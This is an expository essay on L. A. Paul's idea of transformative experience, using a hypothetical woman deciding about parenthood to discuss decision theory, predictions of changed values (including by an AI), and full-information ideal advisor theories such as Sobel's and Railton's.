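# Transformative experience and the prediction of a person's later values

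## Experiences that change what a person values, and the idea of an idealized self

A transformative experience teaches a person something only that experience can teach and changes the person's core values. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Her main example is becoming a parent; the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also lists going to war, moving to a new country and serious illness. People often decide by asking what they want and acting on the answer. Transformative experiences pose a problem for this method because the person may want something else afterward. They pose the same problem for theories that define a person's good by what an improved version of that person would want, and for proposals that an AI should act on that improved version's wishes.

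Maya, a hypothetical woman in her early thirties, prefers to stay childless. She has planned the next ten years around her work and long periods abroad. An AI that knows a great deal about her, and about many other people, tells her that if she became a parent, she would come to value family life above those plans. In this example, the present self is the Maya who hears this prediction, and the later self is the Maya who would exist after some years of parenthood.

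People easily confuse three questions: what Maya can foresee about her own later values, what the AI can foresee about them, and what Maya or anyone else should do with the forecast. Maya may be unable to imagine herself as a parent even though other parents' reports support a decent prediction. Paul accepts something close to this, according to the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020): in her example of a person deciding whether to become a vampire, the testimony of existing vampires might make it overwhelmingly likely that the new one would be happy. But an accurate forecast doesn't settle what to do. An AI could predict with near certainty that someone who took heroin every day for a year would rank it above almost everything else, and nobody would take the prediction as advice to start. Parenthood may well differ from heroin in ways that matter, but those differences have nothing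 to do with how accurate the forecast is.

### Preferences, values and expected utility

A preference is a comparison between options, so Maya prefers staying childless if she wants that more than she wants a child. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, treat preferences as mental states that help to cause choices. Many economists have instead used the word as shorthand for the choices themselves, so that a preference for tea over coffee is just a pattern of choosing tea when both are available. The difference matters for Maya because a tired parent might choose her family every evening for years and care no more about family life than she did before. In that case the AI's forecast would be false, whatever her behaviour.

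A value is broader than a preference. It is a lasting commitment to something the person thinks is worth caring about, such as independence, good work or family, and it can underlie hundreds of preferences. Philosophers in this debate often use "values" and "core preferences" interchangeably, usually without harm.

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents how much a person wants an outcome by a number, its utility. Most choices have uncertain outcomes, so the standard theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

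EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here *a* is an act, *o* is each of its possible outcomes, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the person performs the act, and u(o) is the outcome's utility. The rational act is the one with the highest total. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a university applicant who has a 40 per cent chance of getting in. The applicant assigns a utility of 20 to making the effort and getting in, −10 to making the effort and being rejected, and 0 to not applying. The total for applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is more than 0, so the applicant should apply.

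To illustrate Maya's problem with made-up numbers, suppose parenthood has a 0.7 chance of being easy and a 0.3 chance of being hard.

| Whose utilities | Child, easy (0.7) | Child, hard (0.3) | Expected utility of having a child | Utility of staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present self | 10 | −30 | −2 | 20 |
| Later self | 60 | 20 | 48 | 20 |

Maya should stay childless according to her present self's utilities, but have a child according to her later self's. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful here; whether utilities can be compared across rows is a separate dispute. The probabilities are the same in both rows. Maya could do the arithmetic correctly and still not know which row to use, because the formula works with whatever utilities she supplies.

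Paul raises a further difficulty about the first row. She doubts that someone in Maya's position can put any defensible number on the subjective value of having a child. By "subjective value" she means the value to a person of living through an outcome, including what it is like.

### Two kinds of transformation

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches the person what something is like and they could not have known this without having the experience. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences, values or sense of who they are.

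Tasting a strange food is the usual example of an experience that is only epistemically transformative. Some people love durian and others compare it to dead rats, but a newcomer can't learn how the fruit tastes from such descriptions. They can learn it from one bite, which need not change anything else about them, such as their friends, politics or plans.

Personal transformation can occur alone, as when someone who has held one job in one town for fifteen years comes to care more about security than adventure, though no single day taught them anything they couldn't have imagined at the start. Derek Parfit gives a clearer example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* retells. A young Russian socialist, born into the aristocracy, expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if this happens, she should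 think of him as having ceased to exist. He presumably already knows from his family much of what wealth feels like, and he can describe quite well in advance the change in values that he fears.

Paul argues that nobody knows beforehand what it is like to see and hold their own newborn, and that for most people having a first child also changes what they care about. A new parent may care less about a career, put the child's welfare above their own, or (one of Paul's examples) love the cat less. She holds that prospective parents can't tell beforehand which of these changes will happen, because they depend on what having the child turns out to be like. Not everyone changes in this way, though, and Pereira points out in *Transformative Experiences* that no candidate for a transformative experience is guaranteed to transform everyone who has it. Facts about most parents therefore support the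 AI's forecast about Maya only to the extent that she resembles them.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is an open empirical question whether the new knowledge has to come before the change in values or the two can happen together. Philosophers need an answer too, because a change in values seems much more reasonable when it results from learning something than when it merely accompanies the learning.

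### New information and new values

Strohmaier and Messerli give a simple example of a reasonable change in preference. Someone holds out two lottery tickets, and you don't care which you get. Then you learn that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and you strongly prefer it. This new preference derives from that fact and your existing preference for a winning ticket. Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental when none of the person's other preferences explains or justifies it, and they use "fundamental preference change" only for changes in such preferences.

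In the table above, new information about the odds changes the probabilities but not the utilities. Even if Maya learned that parenthood was certain to go easily for her, having a child would score 10, which is still below 20, so no news about the odds could change her present self's mind. Learning of an outcome she hadn't considered might. Suppose she had assumed that a child would end her work abroad, and her employer now tells her that families are welcome on every posting. She might give having a child and continuing that work a 25, and she would then change her mind without changing her values. In the later self's row, by contrast, the utilities themselves have changed.

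The distinction is much harder to apply to what the AI has told Maya than it is to state. The later Maya might look back and say that she had no idea what she was missing. She could mean that she always wanted a certain kind of closeness and discovered that a child provides it, which would make parenthood rather like the winning ticket. Or she could mean that she used to be indifferent to that kind of closeness and now values it more than anything. The later Maya may not know which of these is true.

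New information can change a person's fundamental preferences without justifying the change, so it doesn't help to check whether information played a part. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after receiving a letter with news of a loved one's death. The news caused the change, but one person's death doesn't give a reason to stop enjoying parties in general, in the way that the winning number gives a reason to want the ticket. Holding a newborn might affect Maya like the lottery result, like the letter, or partly like each.

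Some economists would deny that there is any such change to find. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that one can always explain an apparent change of taste by a stable taste for something deeper. On their account a heroin addict has a constant desire for "euphoria" and faces rising costs in producing it, and a follower of fashion has a constant desire for social distinction, which different clothes supply in different years. Anyone who likes this strategy can apply it to Maya by supposing that she has wanted meaning, or attachment, all along. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that the supposed deeper desires can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. They add that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences presumably reside, and that one might expect pregnancy to do something similar. (Paul mentions hormonal changes in new fathers as well as in mothers.)

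That reply seems partly right. If parenthood alters Maya's brain and body, a change in her fundamental preferences is at least as plausible as a hidden desire that no one, including Maya, had noticed. But the reply doesn't show which part of the change biology accounts for, and Strohmaier and Messerli themselves warn against invoking a change of preference whenever behaviour is puzzling. Most likely, both explanations are partly true of Maya, and there may be no exact fact about how much each contributed.

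### Why anyone appeals to an idealized self

People's wishes are sometimes a poor guide to what is good for them, even by their own standards. Suppose Maya was reluctant to have children partly because she believed she would pass on a serious inherited illness, and a test showed that she doesn't carry it. A friend who helped her stay childless without telling her the result would be serving a wish that Maya herself would disown. Wishes can also be confused. If she preferred a post in Lima to one in Oslo, Oslo to Nairobi, and Nairobi to Lima, she would prefer another post to whichever one she took. An adviser who cares about Maya will look past such errors to what she would want without them. The idealized self extends this idea to a hypothetical Maya who is fully informed and thinks clearly, and whose wishes set the standard for what is good for the real Maya.

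Ideal advisor theory is the view that what is good for a person is what their idealized self would want their actual self to want or do. On this theory, what is good for Maya depends on what a version of her who knew all about both lives would advise her to choose.

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for the goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would pursue what people would agree on wanting if they knew more, thought better and had grown further. It would have to predict these idealized wishes for humanity at large, and the growth could include changes in values as well as gains in knowledge.

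The idealization seems harmless when it only corrects mistakes like the one about the inherited illness. But a fully informed Maya would presumably also know what it is like to be a parent, and learning this may itself change her values. Her idealized self might then side with her later self, and it would be unclear whether the idealization had corrected Maya's view of parenthood or replaced her with someone who likes it.

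### The problem before 2014

The ideas that Paul's book combines predate it. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what they would now desire if they foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of each course open to them. In 1988 David Lewis argued that some experiences can't be adequately imagined in advance. He had never tasted Vegemite, and held that no lesson about it, however thorough, would tell him what it was like. Lewis was writing about the mind, not choice, but if he was right, nobody can meet Sidgwick's condition for a life that differs enough from their own.

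Edna Ullmann-Margalit approached the question through decision theory. *Opting*, her essay in a Berlin yearbook for 1984/85, describes a class of big personal decisions that transform the chooser's beliefs and desires and can't be undone, and that the chooser recognizes as such. The rejected option remains a standard against which the chooser judges their later life. These decisions are hard to assess as rational because people judge an action by the beliefs and desires of the person who performs it, which she called the person's "rationality base", and the decision changes that base. When someone revises only a few beliefs, the effect on the rest can be calculated from where they started. She thought a big decision unsettles too much at once for that calculation, so the chooser cannot tell what the new base will be. Her argument concerns what the chooser can work out, and it leaves open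 whether an outsider with a great deal of data could do better.

As a partial remedy, she suggested breaking the big step into small, reversible ones, such as living together before marrying. Maya can take few such steps toward parenthood.

A footnote to Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man whose case is very close to Maya's. He hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring once they had them. He had a child and became boring, as he had predicted, but he was happy and approved of the character he had once disapproved of. Ullmann-Margalit asked how anyone could assess whether he chose well, and on behalf of which self they would be answering. This man could foresee how he would change. Paul's 2014 book combined this conflict between two sets of values with Lewis's point about experience, so that the person choosing may be unable to foresee the life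 their later self will approve of.

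## Why a person cannot foresee their values after a transformative experience

In Paul's best-known case, a person has one chance to become a modern sort of vampire that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. In *Vampires and life decisions*, a short version of the argument published by Oxford University Press, the person's friends led similar lives and have all accepted already. They love being vampires but can't explain it to a human, who would have to become a vampire to know what it's like. Paul concludes that the person can't rationally accept or refuse on the basis of what vampire life would be like, because they don't know what it would be like.

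She thinks that Maya's choice has the same structure. In outline, her argument runs:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome that matters to the choice.
2. Some of an outcome's value to the person lies in what it is like to live through it, and this part may be large enough to outweigh the rest.
3. If the person has never had an experience of that kind, only living through it can reveal what it is like, and so what that part is worth to them.
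4. The person therefore can't fill in the utility of the outcome, or the expected utility of an act that might lead to it.

If Maya decides by asking herself what parenthood would be like, then on this argument her choice isn't rational, whichever way it goes.

Premise 1 requires only a rough idea of how good parenthood would be for Maya, since Paul allows ordinary people approximation, ignorance and some mistaken beliefs. Many decision theorists would still reject the premise, because they treat a utility as only a numerical summary of preferences the person already has. On their view, nobody needs to consult their utilities before choosing, and Maya's preference for staying childless is rational as long as it fits with her other preferences. Paul instead assumes that utilities are real states of mind and that decision theory should guide deliberation as well as evaluate the resulting choices,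 as Daniel Villiger (2024) explains in a review of the debate. If the theory only evaluated choices, someone who tried for a baby because it rained on their birthday would have chosen rationally, provided the choice happened to maximize expected utility. Paul's assumptions seem fair here because Maya wants help making up her mind, and a theory that takes her preferences as given won't provide it.

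Premise 2 has to allow that what parenthood is like could outweigh other considerations, because people have other reasons for having children. One of Paul's examples is a person who wants to pass on some of their DNA. They can value that without knowing anything about life as a parent. But if that life turned out to be awful enough, it would outweigh the value of passing on their DNA, so they can't base the choice on that value alone.

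To support premise 3, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour and the brain. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Philosophers dispute what sort of knowledge this is, but Paul only needs the claim that Mary lacked it before. Because she didn't know how red would look to her, she didn't know whether seeing it would bring her joy or fear, or what desires it would give her. Even if someone had told her to expect joy, she wouldn't have known what it would be like to feel that joy while looking at red.

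Paul thinks parenthood is similar because so much depends on the parent's attachment to one particular child. In *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to scientists, Paul (2014) argued that the child's own characteristics largely shape this attachment, and the child doesn't exist yet. Maya can picture herself holding a baby, but Paul regards this as fiction and thinks she can't learn from it what holding her own baby would be worth to her.

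### The scale of values changes too

Even if Maya could find out exactly what parenthood would be like, she would still have to judge it by some set of values, and parenthood would probably change the values she has. In the same talk, Paul describes a happily child-free person who receives much the same forecast as Maya, from researchers and from friends. If this person should maximize utility, and her later utilities count, then apparently she should give up her present self for one she doesn't want to be.

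The change in values also makes imagination less reliable. When Maya imagines a night awake with a sick child, she judges it by her present values, but as a parent she would judge it by different ones. So even if she pictures the events accurately, she could be wrong about how much she would mind them. A human who imagines drinking blood as a vampire has the same problem.

Still, a person could know their later values and have difficulty choosing between those and their present ones. In the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines that he knows both the utilities he has now and the ones he would have as a parent. He would still have to choose between two sets of values, like Ullmann-Margalit's man who foresaw that fatherhood would make him boring. Pettigrew thinks that orthodox decision theory needs a substantial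 extension to handle this choice, and he later proposed giving weights to a person's different selves. Ignorance of one's own utilities seems to him an ordinary kind of uncertainty. Most of Paul's critics have also concentrated on the ignorance.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for Maya to ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, rather than try to predict what it would be like. Paul calls the value of such a discovery revelatory value, and holds that a discovery has it whether the resulting life is good or bad. Maya can judge now whether she wants this discovery, so she has a value to put into the formula.

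In *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, Bykvist (2019) agrees that the proposal works for trying a durian, since a curious person in no danger, with nothing else at stake, can sensibly eat one just to find out how it tastes. But he thinks the same reason would sound frivolous and self-absorbed if someone gave it for joining a war or having a child.

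Bykvist also raises a more serious problem. If discovering parenthood is valuable because of how the discovery feels, Maya can't know its value until she has made it, so the original problem remains. Paul could reply that discoveries feel enough alike for Maya to extrapolate from earlier ones. But then, as Bykvist says, she could extrapolate to parenthood itself from her experience of lack of sleep, strong attachment and devotion to someone vulnerable, and she wouldn't need to ask about the value of discovery instead.

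Alternatively, Maya might value knowledge of new kinds of life for its own sake, whatever the discovery feels like. That value would then be one consideration among others, and Paul needs to explain why the unknown value of living as a parent couldn't outweigh it, just as it could outweigh a genetic legacy. Villiger reports that nobody has explained this. He adds that revelation can't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and emigrating, since both would bring discoveries. These objections look decisive against revelation as a general method of choosing, although some people may well have children partly out of curiosity.

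### What other people's experience can tell her

A more direct reply is that Maya doesn't need to know what parenthood is like to estimate what it would be worth to her. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that premise 3 conflates knowing what an experience is like with knowing its value. Most people don't know what a year of complete isolation in a high-security prison is like, but they can safely judge that it would be bad.

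Their Mystery Closet example makes the same point about a good experience. Customers at a funfair can enter a closet for free and have an experience that almost none of them will have had before. Thousands have gone in, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Someone who hasn't gone in can't imagine the experience, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in. Mixed reports can also guide a choice. If half of the people who have eaten durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer with no other evidence can give each response a probability of 0.5 and decide according to her attitude to risk.

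Dougherty and colleagues also point out that if Paul's argument succeeded, the expected utility of many ordinary choices would be undefined. Accepting a first date, for example, carries a small chance of eventual parenthood. The same problem would affect almost any decision that might lead to grief, falling in love or a first flight. This is a good reason to suspect that one of the premises is too strong.

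Nathaniel Sharadin (2015) goes further and defends the ordinary method of asking what parenthood would be like. In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, he argues that what an experience is like for someone depends entirely on other facts about the experience and on what that person is like. Maya can find out a good deal about both, so she can form reasonable expectations. But facts can determine what an experience is like without enabling anyone to work it out. Jackson's Mary knows all the scientific facts about light and eyes, yet she is still surprised when she first sees red. Sharadin, however, claims only that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. He may be right about parenthood, because it has more in common with Maya's past than red has with grey.

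### Probabilities over one's own utilities

Pettigrew shows how the formula could include evidence of this kind. He starts with a room where a visitor will either gain or lose £5 but doesn't know which, and so in a sense doesn't know the utility of entering. The standard remedy is to treat this as uncertainty about the world, give each result a probability, and calculate the expected utility as usual.

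Vegemite is harder, because someone who has never eaten it may be unable to list the possible tastes. If it will taste like something they have eaten before, and they just don't know what, the remedy still works. If the taste will be entirely new to them, it doesn't. For that case Pettigrew leaves out the tastes and lists the possible utilities:

V(A) = Σ u × p(my utility for A is u)

Here V(A) is the value of act *A*, and each possible utility *u* is weighted by the probability that it is the right one. Suppose that a person's utility for tasting Vegemite is −100, −50, 10, 20 or 30, and they have no evidence about which. If they give each a probability of 1/5, the value of tasting it is −18. If not tasting it has a value of 0, they should not taste it. Friends' reports would raise some of the probabilities and lower others.

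Paul doubts that parents' reports of happiness are reliable, because parents in some societies are under strong pressure to say they are happy. Pettigrew replies that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, can allow for this by giving the claim less weight the more likely an unhappy parent is to make it. Paul also worries about the reference class, because Maya should give most weight to people who are relevantly like her but may not know who they are. Pettigrew accepts that this is a problem but denies that it is particular to transformative experiences, since a doctor also faces it when deciding which group of past patients best predicts how a new patient will respond to a drug.

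In the comments below the post, Paul replies with a dilemma. Maya may need only a bare utility number, but she can't use her imagination to narrow the range of possible numbers, so her uncertainty will be vast and having a child will be like rolling a many-sided die. Or she may need to understand what the number stands for in lived experience, in which case she can't get what she needs and will have to decide on some other basis, such as wanting more help on the farm. Pettigrew accepts the bare number because he thinks a great strength of decision theory is that it can compare very different outcomes by their utilities alone. Paul later agrees that orthodox decision theory can handle the problem in his way, but she finds the solution unacceptable for choices as serious as having a child.

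Pettigrew's argument seems stronger. People can narrow a range of numbers without relying on imagination, and if nine in ten people very like Maya were glad to have become parents, her choice would be nothing like rolling a die. It's also unclear how much imagination would have helped. According to Villiger, a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) found that people predict their own feelings no worse for transformative outcomes than for familiar ones. This is only weak evidence that people can foresee their values, since they might predict their feelings badly in both cases, and a feeling isn't a core value. But the finding removes one reason to think that imagination fails for parenthood in a way it doesn't for a new job.

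Paul's remaining objection is that a choice based on other people's data can be rational without being authentic, but she allows some exceptions. Villiger notes that Paul thinks someone can rationally and authentically refuse an experience such as taking heroin, without imagining it first, when science can establish with very high accuracy that it will be bad for them in the long run.

### Possibilities the person cannot describe

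Pettigrew's formula lets Maya choose without knowing what the possible outcomes are. Steele and Stefánsson (2022) think this gap in her knowledge is the central issue. According to Villiger, they treat transformative experience as one instance of the wider problem of how to act rationally when one's awareness is going to grow.

Standard decision theory assumes that people know the possible outcomes and are uncertain only about which will occur. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella knows that it will either rain or stay dry, and how each would affect their clothes. Someone planning around future scientific breakthroughs may lack the concepts needed to describe the possibilities, but they know that they lack them. Bykvist reads Paul's cases as similar to this one, since Maya knows that she would understand something after having a child that she can't describe beforehand.

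If this is right, Paul's problem is real but much less unusual than the vampire example suggests. People make sensible plans while expecting science to surprise them. Maya could leave some probability for lives much better or worse than any she has pictured, although the formula doesn't specify how much. Paul doesn't seem to resist the comparison. In the same exchange with Pettigrew, she mentions work on "unknown unknowns" and says she is developing a model of big choices along those lines with John Quiggin.

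### How much it matters what parenthood is like

Some critics accept that Maya can't know what parenthood would be like but deny that she needs to. Antti Kauppinen argued in 2015 that people should base life choices on whether an option contributes to something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. Villiger describes him as treating subjective value as generally irrelevant to such choices. On this view, Maya can decide against a child based on her work and the plans she has made around it, without imagining what having one would be like. This is partly right, because people do admire lives that were hard to live. But if Maya knew that an option would make her miserable for decades, its fit with her earlier efforts would be a poor reason to choose it. And since parenthood may change her commitments, she would also have to decide which ones the choice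 should fit.

Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, argue instead that for most people, subjective value carries too little weight to make their choices irrational. They give each consideration a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In their example, a woman gives 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to cost and 0.25 to the subjective value of parenthood, meaning what it would be like for her. Her partner very much wants a child, and the costs favour neither option. Before subjective value is counted, having a child therefore scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. Even if subjective value counted entirely in favour of staying childless, that option would reach only 0.425, so she can choose rationally without knowing what parenthood would be like. Subjective value can always outweigh the other considerations only if its weight is 0.5 or more.

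Reuter and Messerli recruited 181 participants online to find out what weights people use, and gave 81 of them the parenthood case. Excluding those who already had children left 53. These participants imagined deciding whether to have a child and rated six considerations from 0 to 10. One of the six, imagining the experiences and emotions of being a parent, represented subjective value. It ranked fourth, with an average of 17 per cent of the total weight. Reuter and Messerli then checked every combination in which the other five considerations could each favour or oppose having a child. In about 65 per cent of these, subjective value couldn't have changed the result, and they conclude that people have roughly that chance of choosing rationally.

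These numbers show less than they seem to. A participant who rated all six items equally would have given each a share of 16.7 per cent, which is almost the same as the 17 per cent found. Someone who gave subjective value a 10 could have reached the threshold of one half only if their ratings for the other five items totalled 10 or less. The 65 per cent is an output of the model. Reuter and Messerli say that they didn't ask which option each consideration favoured, and so didn't measure how many people choose rationally. Their model also caps how strongly any consideration can favour an option, which excludes by assumption the extreme values that Paul is worried about. Villiger defends Paul on this point, arguing that an unknown subjective value might always outweigh the known ones.

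Paul and two psychologists suspected a different flaw. People tend to give little weight to things they find hard to evaluate, even when they care about them. A buyer who can't judge the clarity of a diamond will choose by size, and would care about clarity if someone taught them to see it. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, proposed that Reuter and Messerli's participants had treated subjective value in the same way. They repeated the survey with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40 and found the same ranking:

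| Consideration | Mean rating, Reuter and Messerli | Mean rating, Chituc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Financial and other external costs | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Consistency with life goals | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent will feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Openness to becoming a different person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

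They then asked the 100 participants to imagine a machine that could transport them for 24 hours into a possible future in which they had a child, and return them with vivid memories and no time lost. Of the participants, 76 per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those would pay for the trip. The median price was $150, but the mean was $137,450 because a few people offered far more, up to $10 million. Interest was strongest, at 96 per cent, among people who wanted children but weren't certain. It was 47 per cent among those who were very certain that they didn't want children.

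People do seem to want to know what parenthood would be like, especially when they are undecided, which is good evidence against the idea that they hardly care. This evidence doesn't show that subjective value would outweigh everything else if people could evaluate it, and the money was hypothetical. Chituc and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants might simply have wanted a day in their own future, and they planned to test this by offering the machine to parents considering a second child. Together, the two surveys support premise 2 reasonably well for many people, though probably not for everyone.

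Villiger's own proposal, from 2023, is a compromise. He accepts that subjective value could outweigh everything else, but he thinks the person's own desires, checked against other people's reports, can hint at whether it will be good or bad. Suppose someone longs for a child. If the life-changing things they longed for in the past mostly turned out well, and people who had wanted children mostly report being happy as parents, then the person has some reason to expect a good experience. They can then decide based on the other considerations. This seems sensible, although few people have made enough life-changing choices to have much of a record. It offers Maya very little, because she doesn't want a child.

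### What someone else could predict

Paul's first two premises apply to anyone predicting how Maya would value parenthood. An AI making that prediction would have to consider what parenthood would be like for her, since she probably cares about that, and it would need at least rough values to compare her life with a child to her life without one.

If only living through an experience reveals what it is like, Maya can't imagine what parenthood would be like for her. An AI may not be able to imagine it either, if an AI has an imagination at all, but it doesn't need to in order to estimate how highly Maya would come to rate parenthood. Similarly, someone who has never been inside the Mystery Closet can use the reports from it to make a prediction about the next customer. So Maya can't fill the blank in her formula by introspection, but somebody else's estimate might fill it.

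In a footnote to her 2015 paper, Paul allows that Jackson's Mary, who has a complete science of the brain, might know which brain states seeing red would cause in her and then, at least arguably, which beliefs and desires would follow. Paul sets this possibility aside because ordinary people making decisions have no such knowledge. No existing AI has it either. But Paul distinguishes knowing which desires a person will have from knowing what it will be like to have them, and a forecast requires only the first.

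An outsider could also try to predict how Maya's scale of values would change by studying how people like her have changed. But no amount of information about her future would determine which scale she should use. An AI would also face the difficulties Paul raised about other people's reports. Some parents exaggerate their happiness, and all of them differ from Maya in ways that may or may not matter.

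## Why an idealized self must learn what unlived lives are like

Maya can't know what parenthood would be like for her, but we can describe a hypothetical Maya who does. Several ideal advisor theories, called full-information accounts, rely on an idealized self like this, who knows everything that bears on the choice. If a fully informed Maya is possible, and the real Maya has reason to listen to her, then her preferences could settle which life is better for the real one. David Sobel and Connie Rosati cast doubt on both conditions in the mid-1990s. Villiger lists Sobel and Rosati among the moral philosophers who discussed the effects of transformative experiences before Paul.

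### From motives and information to a ranking

Richard Brandt (1979) calls a desire rational if a person would have it after picturing to himself, vividly and repeatedly, all the information whose content could affect his desires (Velleman 1988). Brandt then defines "good" as "rational to desire". If Maya would still want to stay childless after picturing all this information, then staying childless is good for her on Brandt's account.

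Peter Railton's 1986 account adds an adviser. For any person A, he imagines an idealized A+ who reasons without error and has complete knowledge of the world, including A's history, psychology and possible futures. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong forum post by crazy88 and a co-author, illustrates why A+ has to consider A's situation rather than its own. Someone who wants to see a film needs to look up when it starts. Their fully informed counterpart already knows and has no wish to look it up, but doing so is still good for the person who doesn't know.

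Both accounts in effect rank the lives open to Maya, based on her motives and complete, vivid information. The ranking can be true of her even if she would reject it today.

A person is supposed to accept what her idealized self wants for her because it comes from her own motives, corrected only by information. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, mentions a thirsty person who stops wanting the liquid in a glass on learning that it is poison. Railton wanted to avoid any account on which a person's good could be "intolerably alienating" to that person. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Eating pineapple would be good for them, and this good would not be alien to them because they would enjoy it.

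David Enoch objected in 2005 that it is hard to say why the idealized self should have better information than the real one. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it would always be right, and there would be no reason to check it. Full-information accounts seem to resemble a watch that determines the time. On the sort of view that Joe Carlsmith examines in *On the limits of idealized values*, the idealized self's attitudes make something valuable for the person rather than detect its value.

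Sobel replies that there is an independent fact for the idealized self to get right, namely what each option would be like. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will clear the taster's palate between flavours and vary the order, without having decided beforehand which flavour should win. Similarly, if Maya pictures parenthood wrongly, what she rejects is the life she has imagined and not the one she would have. Sobel borrows a phrase from Sidgwick for what the idealized self needs: a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of each option. (Sidgwick meant a person's own complete grasp of a future life, whereas the AI's forecast about Maya is a prediction of her values.)

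This is a good answer to Enoch, but it works only if the idealized self can know what each life is like. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't provide this knowledge. So Paul's problem extends beyond ordinary people with limited information.

### Learning about a life from a report

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) had already argued that the approach is unworkable. He considered the ways an idealized self might learn about lives the actual person hasn't lived, and found fault with each.

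In one of Maya's possible lives, she has a daughter and raises her in one city. In another, she has no children and spends twenty years working in Lima, Oslo and Nairobi. Her idealized self has to say which of the two is better for her.

Sobel thinks a complete description of both lives may not be enough for the idealized Maya, because some experiences are revelatory. In a passage that Villiger quotes, Sobel writes that people can be vividly aware of certain facts and still "dead to the import" that they later find in them. The idealized Maya might know from the description that she will be frightened one night when her daughter has a fever, and still not appreciate how much the child's recovery matters to the frightened mother.

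The description could include the mother's numerical rating of her life. But she rated it by her own values, and the traveller in Lima would rate it differently by hers. An idealized Maya who merely copied out both ratings would not have made a judgment of her own.

Anton Tupa defended judgment by report in a 2006 dissertation. He thinks that facts which can be put into words are enough to assess a life. Gwern, in the post *Against utilitarianism*, quotes him as having "a hard time seeing" how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. Dougherty and colleagues' prison example partly supports him, since nobody needs to spend a year in isolation to know that it would be bad.

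But that judgment is easy because the prison year is so much worse than the alternatives. Maya's two lives may be close in value, and a definition of her good has to be right about close cases too. If she only wants to choose sensibly, she can rely on an estimate that may be wrong. But the idealized self's ranking is supposed to be what makes one life better for her, so if the idealized self misunderstood the lives, there would be no more accurate ranking to correct it by.

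### Living the lives in turn

The idealized Maya might instead live both lives, one after the other, remembering the first during the second. Sobel objects that memories of earlier lives would distort the experience of later ones. Nobody could learn this way what each of their possible first kisses would be like, because only one would come first. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell 2006) adds that the news of Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect only in the first life that included it.

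If the idealized Maya starts with the working life, it goes as it would for the real Maya. She then has her daughter after twenty years abroad, so she doesn't feel, as the real Maya might, that she gave up those years to become a parent. In the reverse order, she arrives in Lima remembering a daughter who has never existed in this life, and grieves through years that the real Maya might have loved. In this example both orders make family life look better than it should, so averaging the two results wouldn't remove the distortion.

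If two copies of Maya each lived only one of the lives, neither life would spoil the other, but neither copy could compare the two lives.

Sobel also considers an amnesia version. The idealized Maya lives one life, forgets it completely, lives the other, and then recovers both sets of memories, so each life feels as it should while she is living it. According to crazy88 and the co-author, Sobel thinks this is the most plausible model, but he worries that the process might drive her insane. The theory could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual Maya to set a standard for her would go mad.

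Even if she stays sane, remembering a life is different from living it. When her memories return, she judges with one set of values, which both lives have shaped. She remembers putting her daughter to bed and taking a night flight to Nairobi, but her point of view is neither the mother's nor the traveller's. She may judge an evening quite differently from how she judged it at the time.

Campbell makes the difficulty more extreme by imagining a person who could become either a sadist or a philanthropist. Campbell concedes that nobody could fully appreciate the philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and the sadist's delight in causing it at the same moment, but denies that comparing them requires this. People can't fully appreciate chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment either, and they still know which they prefer.

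In Campbell's own model, the idealized self relives pairs of lives under amnesia as often as it likes. The more satisfying life in each pair gets 2 points, or each gets 1 if the idealized self can't tell which is more satisfying. Suppose it can't tell between X and Y, or between Y and Z, but finds X clearly more satisfying than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so the three lives have a definite order despite the two ties. Campbell expects any idealized judge to reach much the same order, because how satisfying a life feels is a fact about that life.

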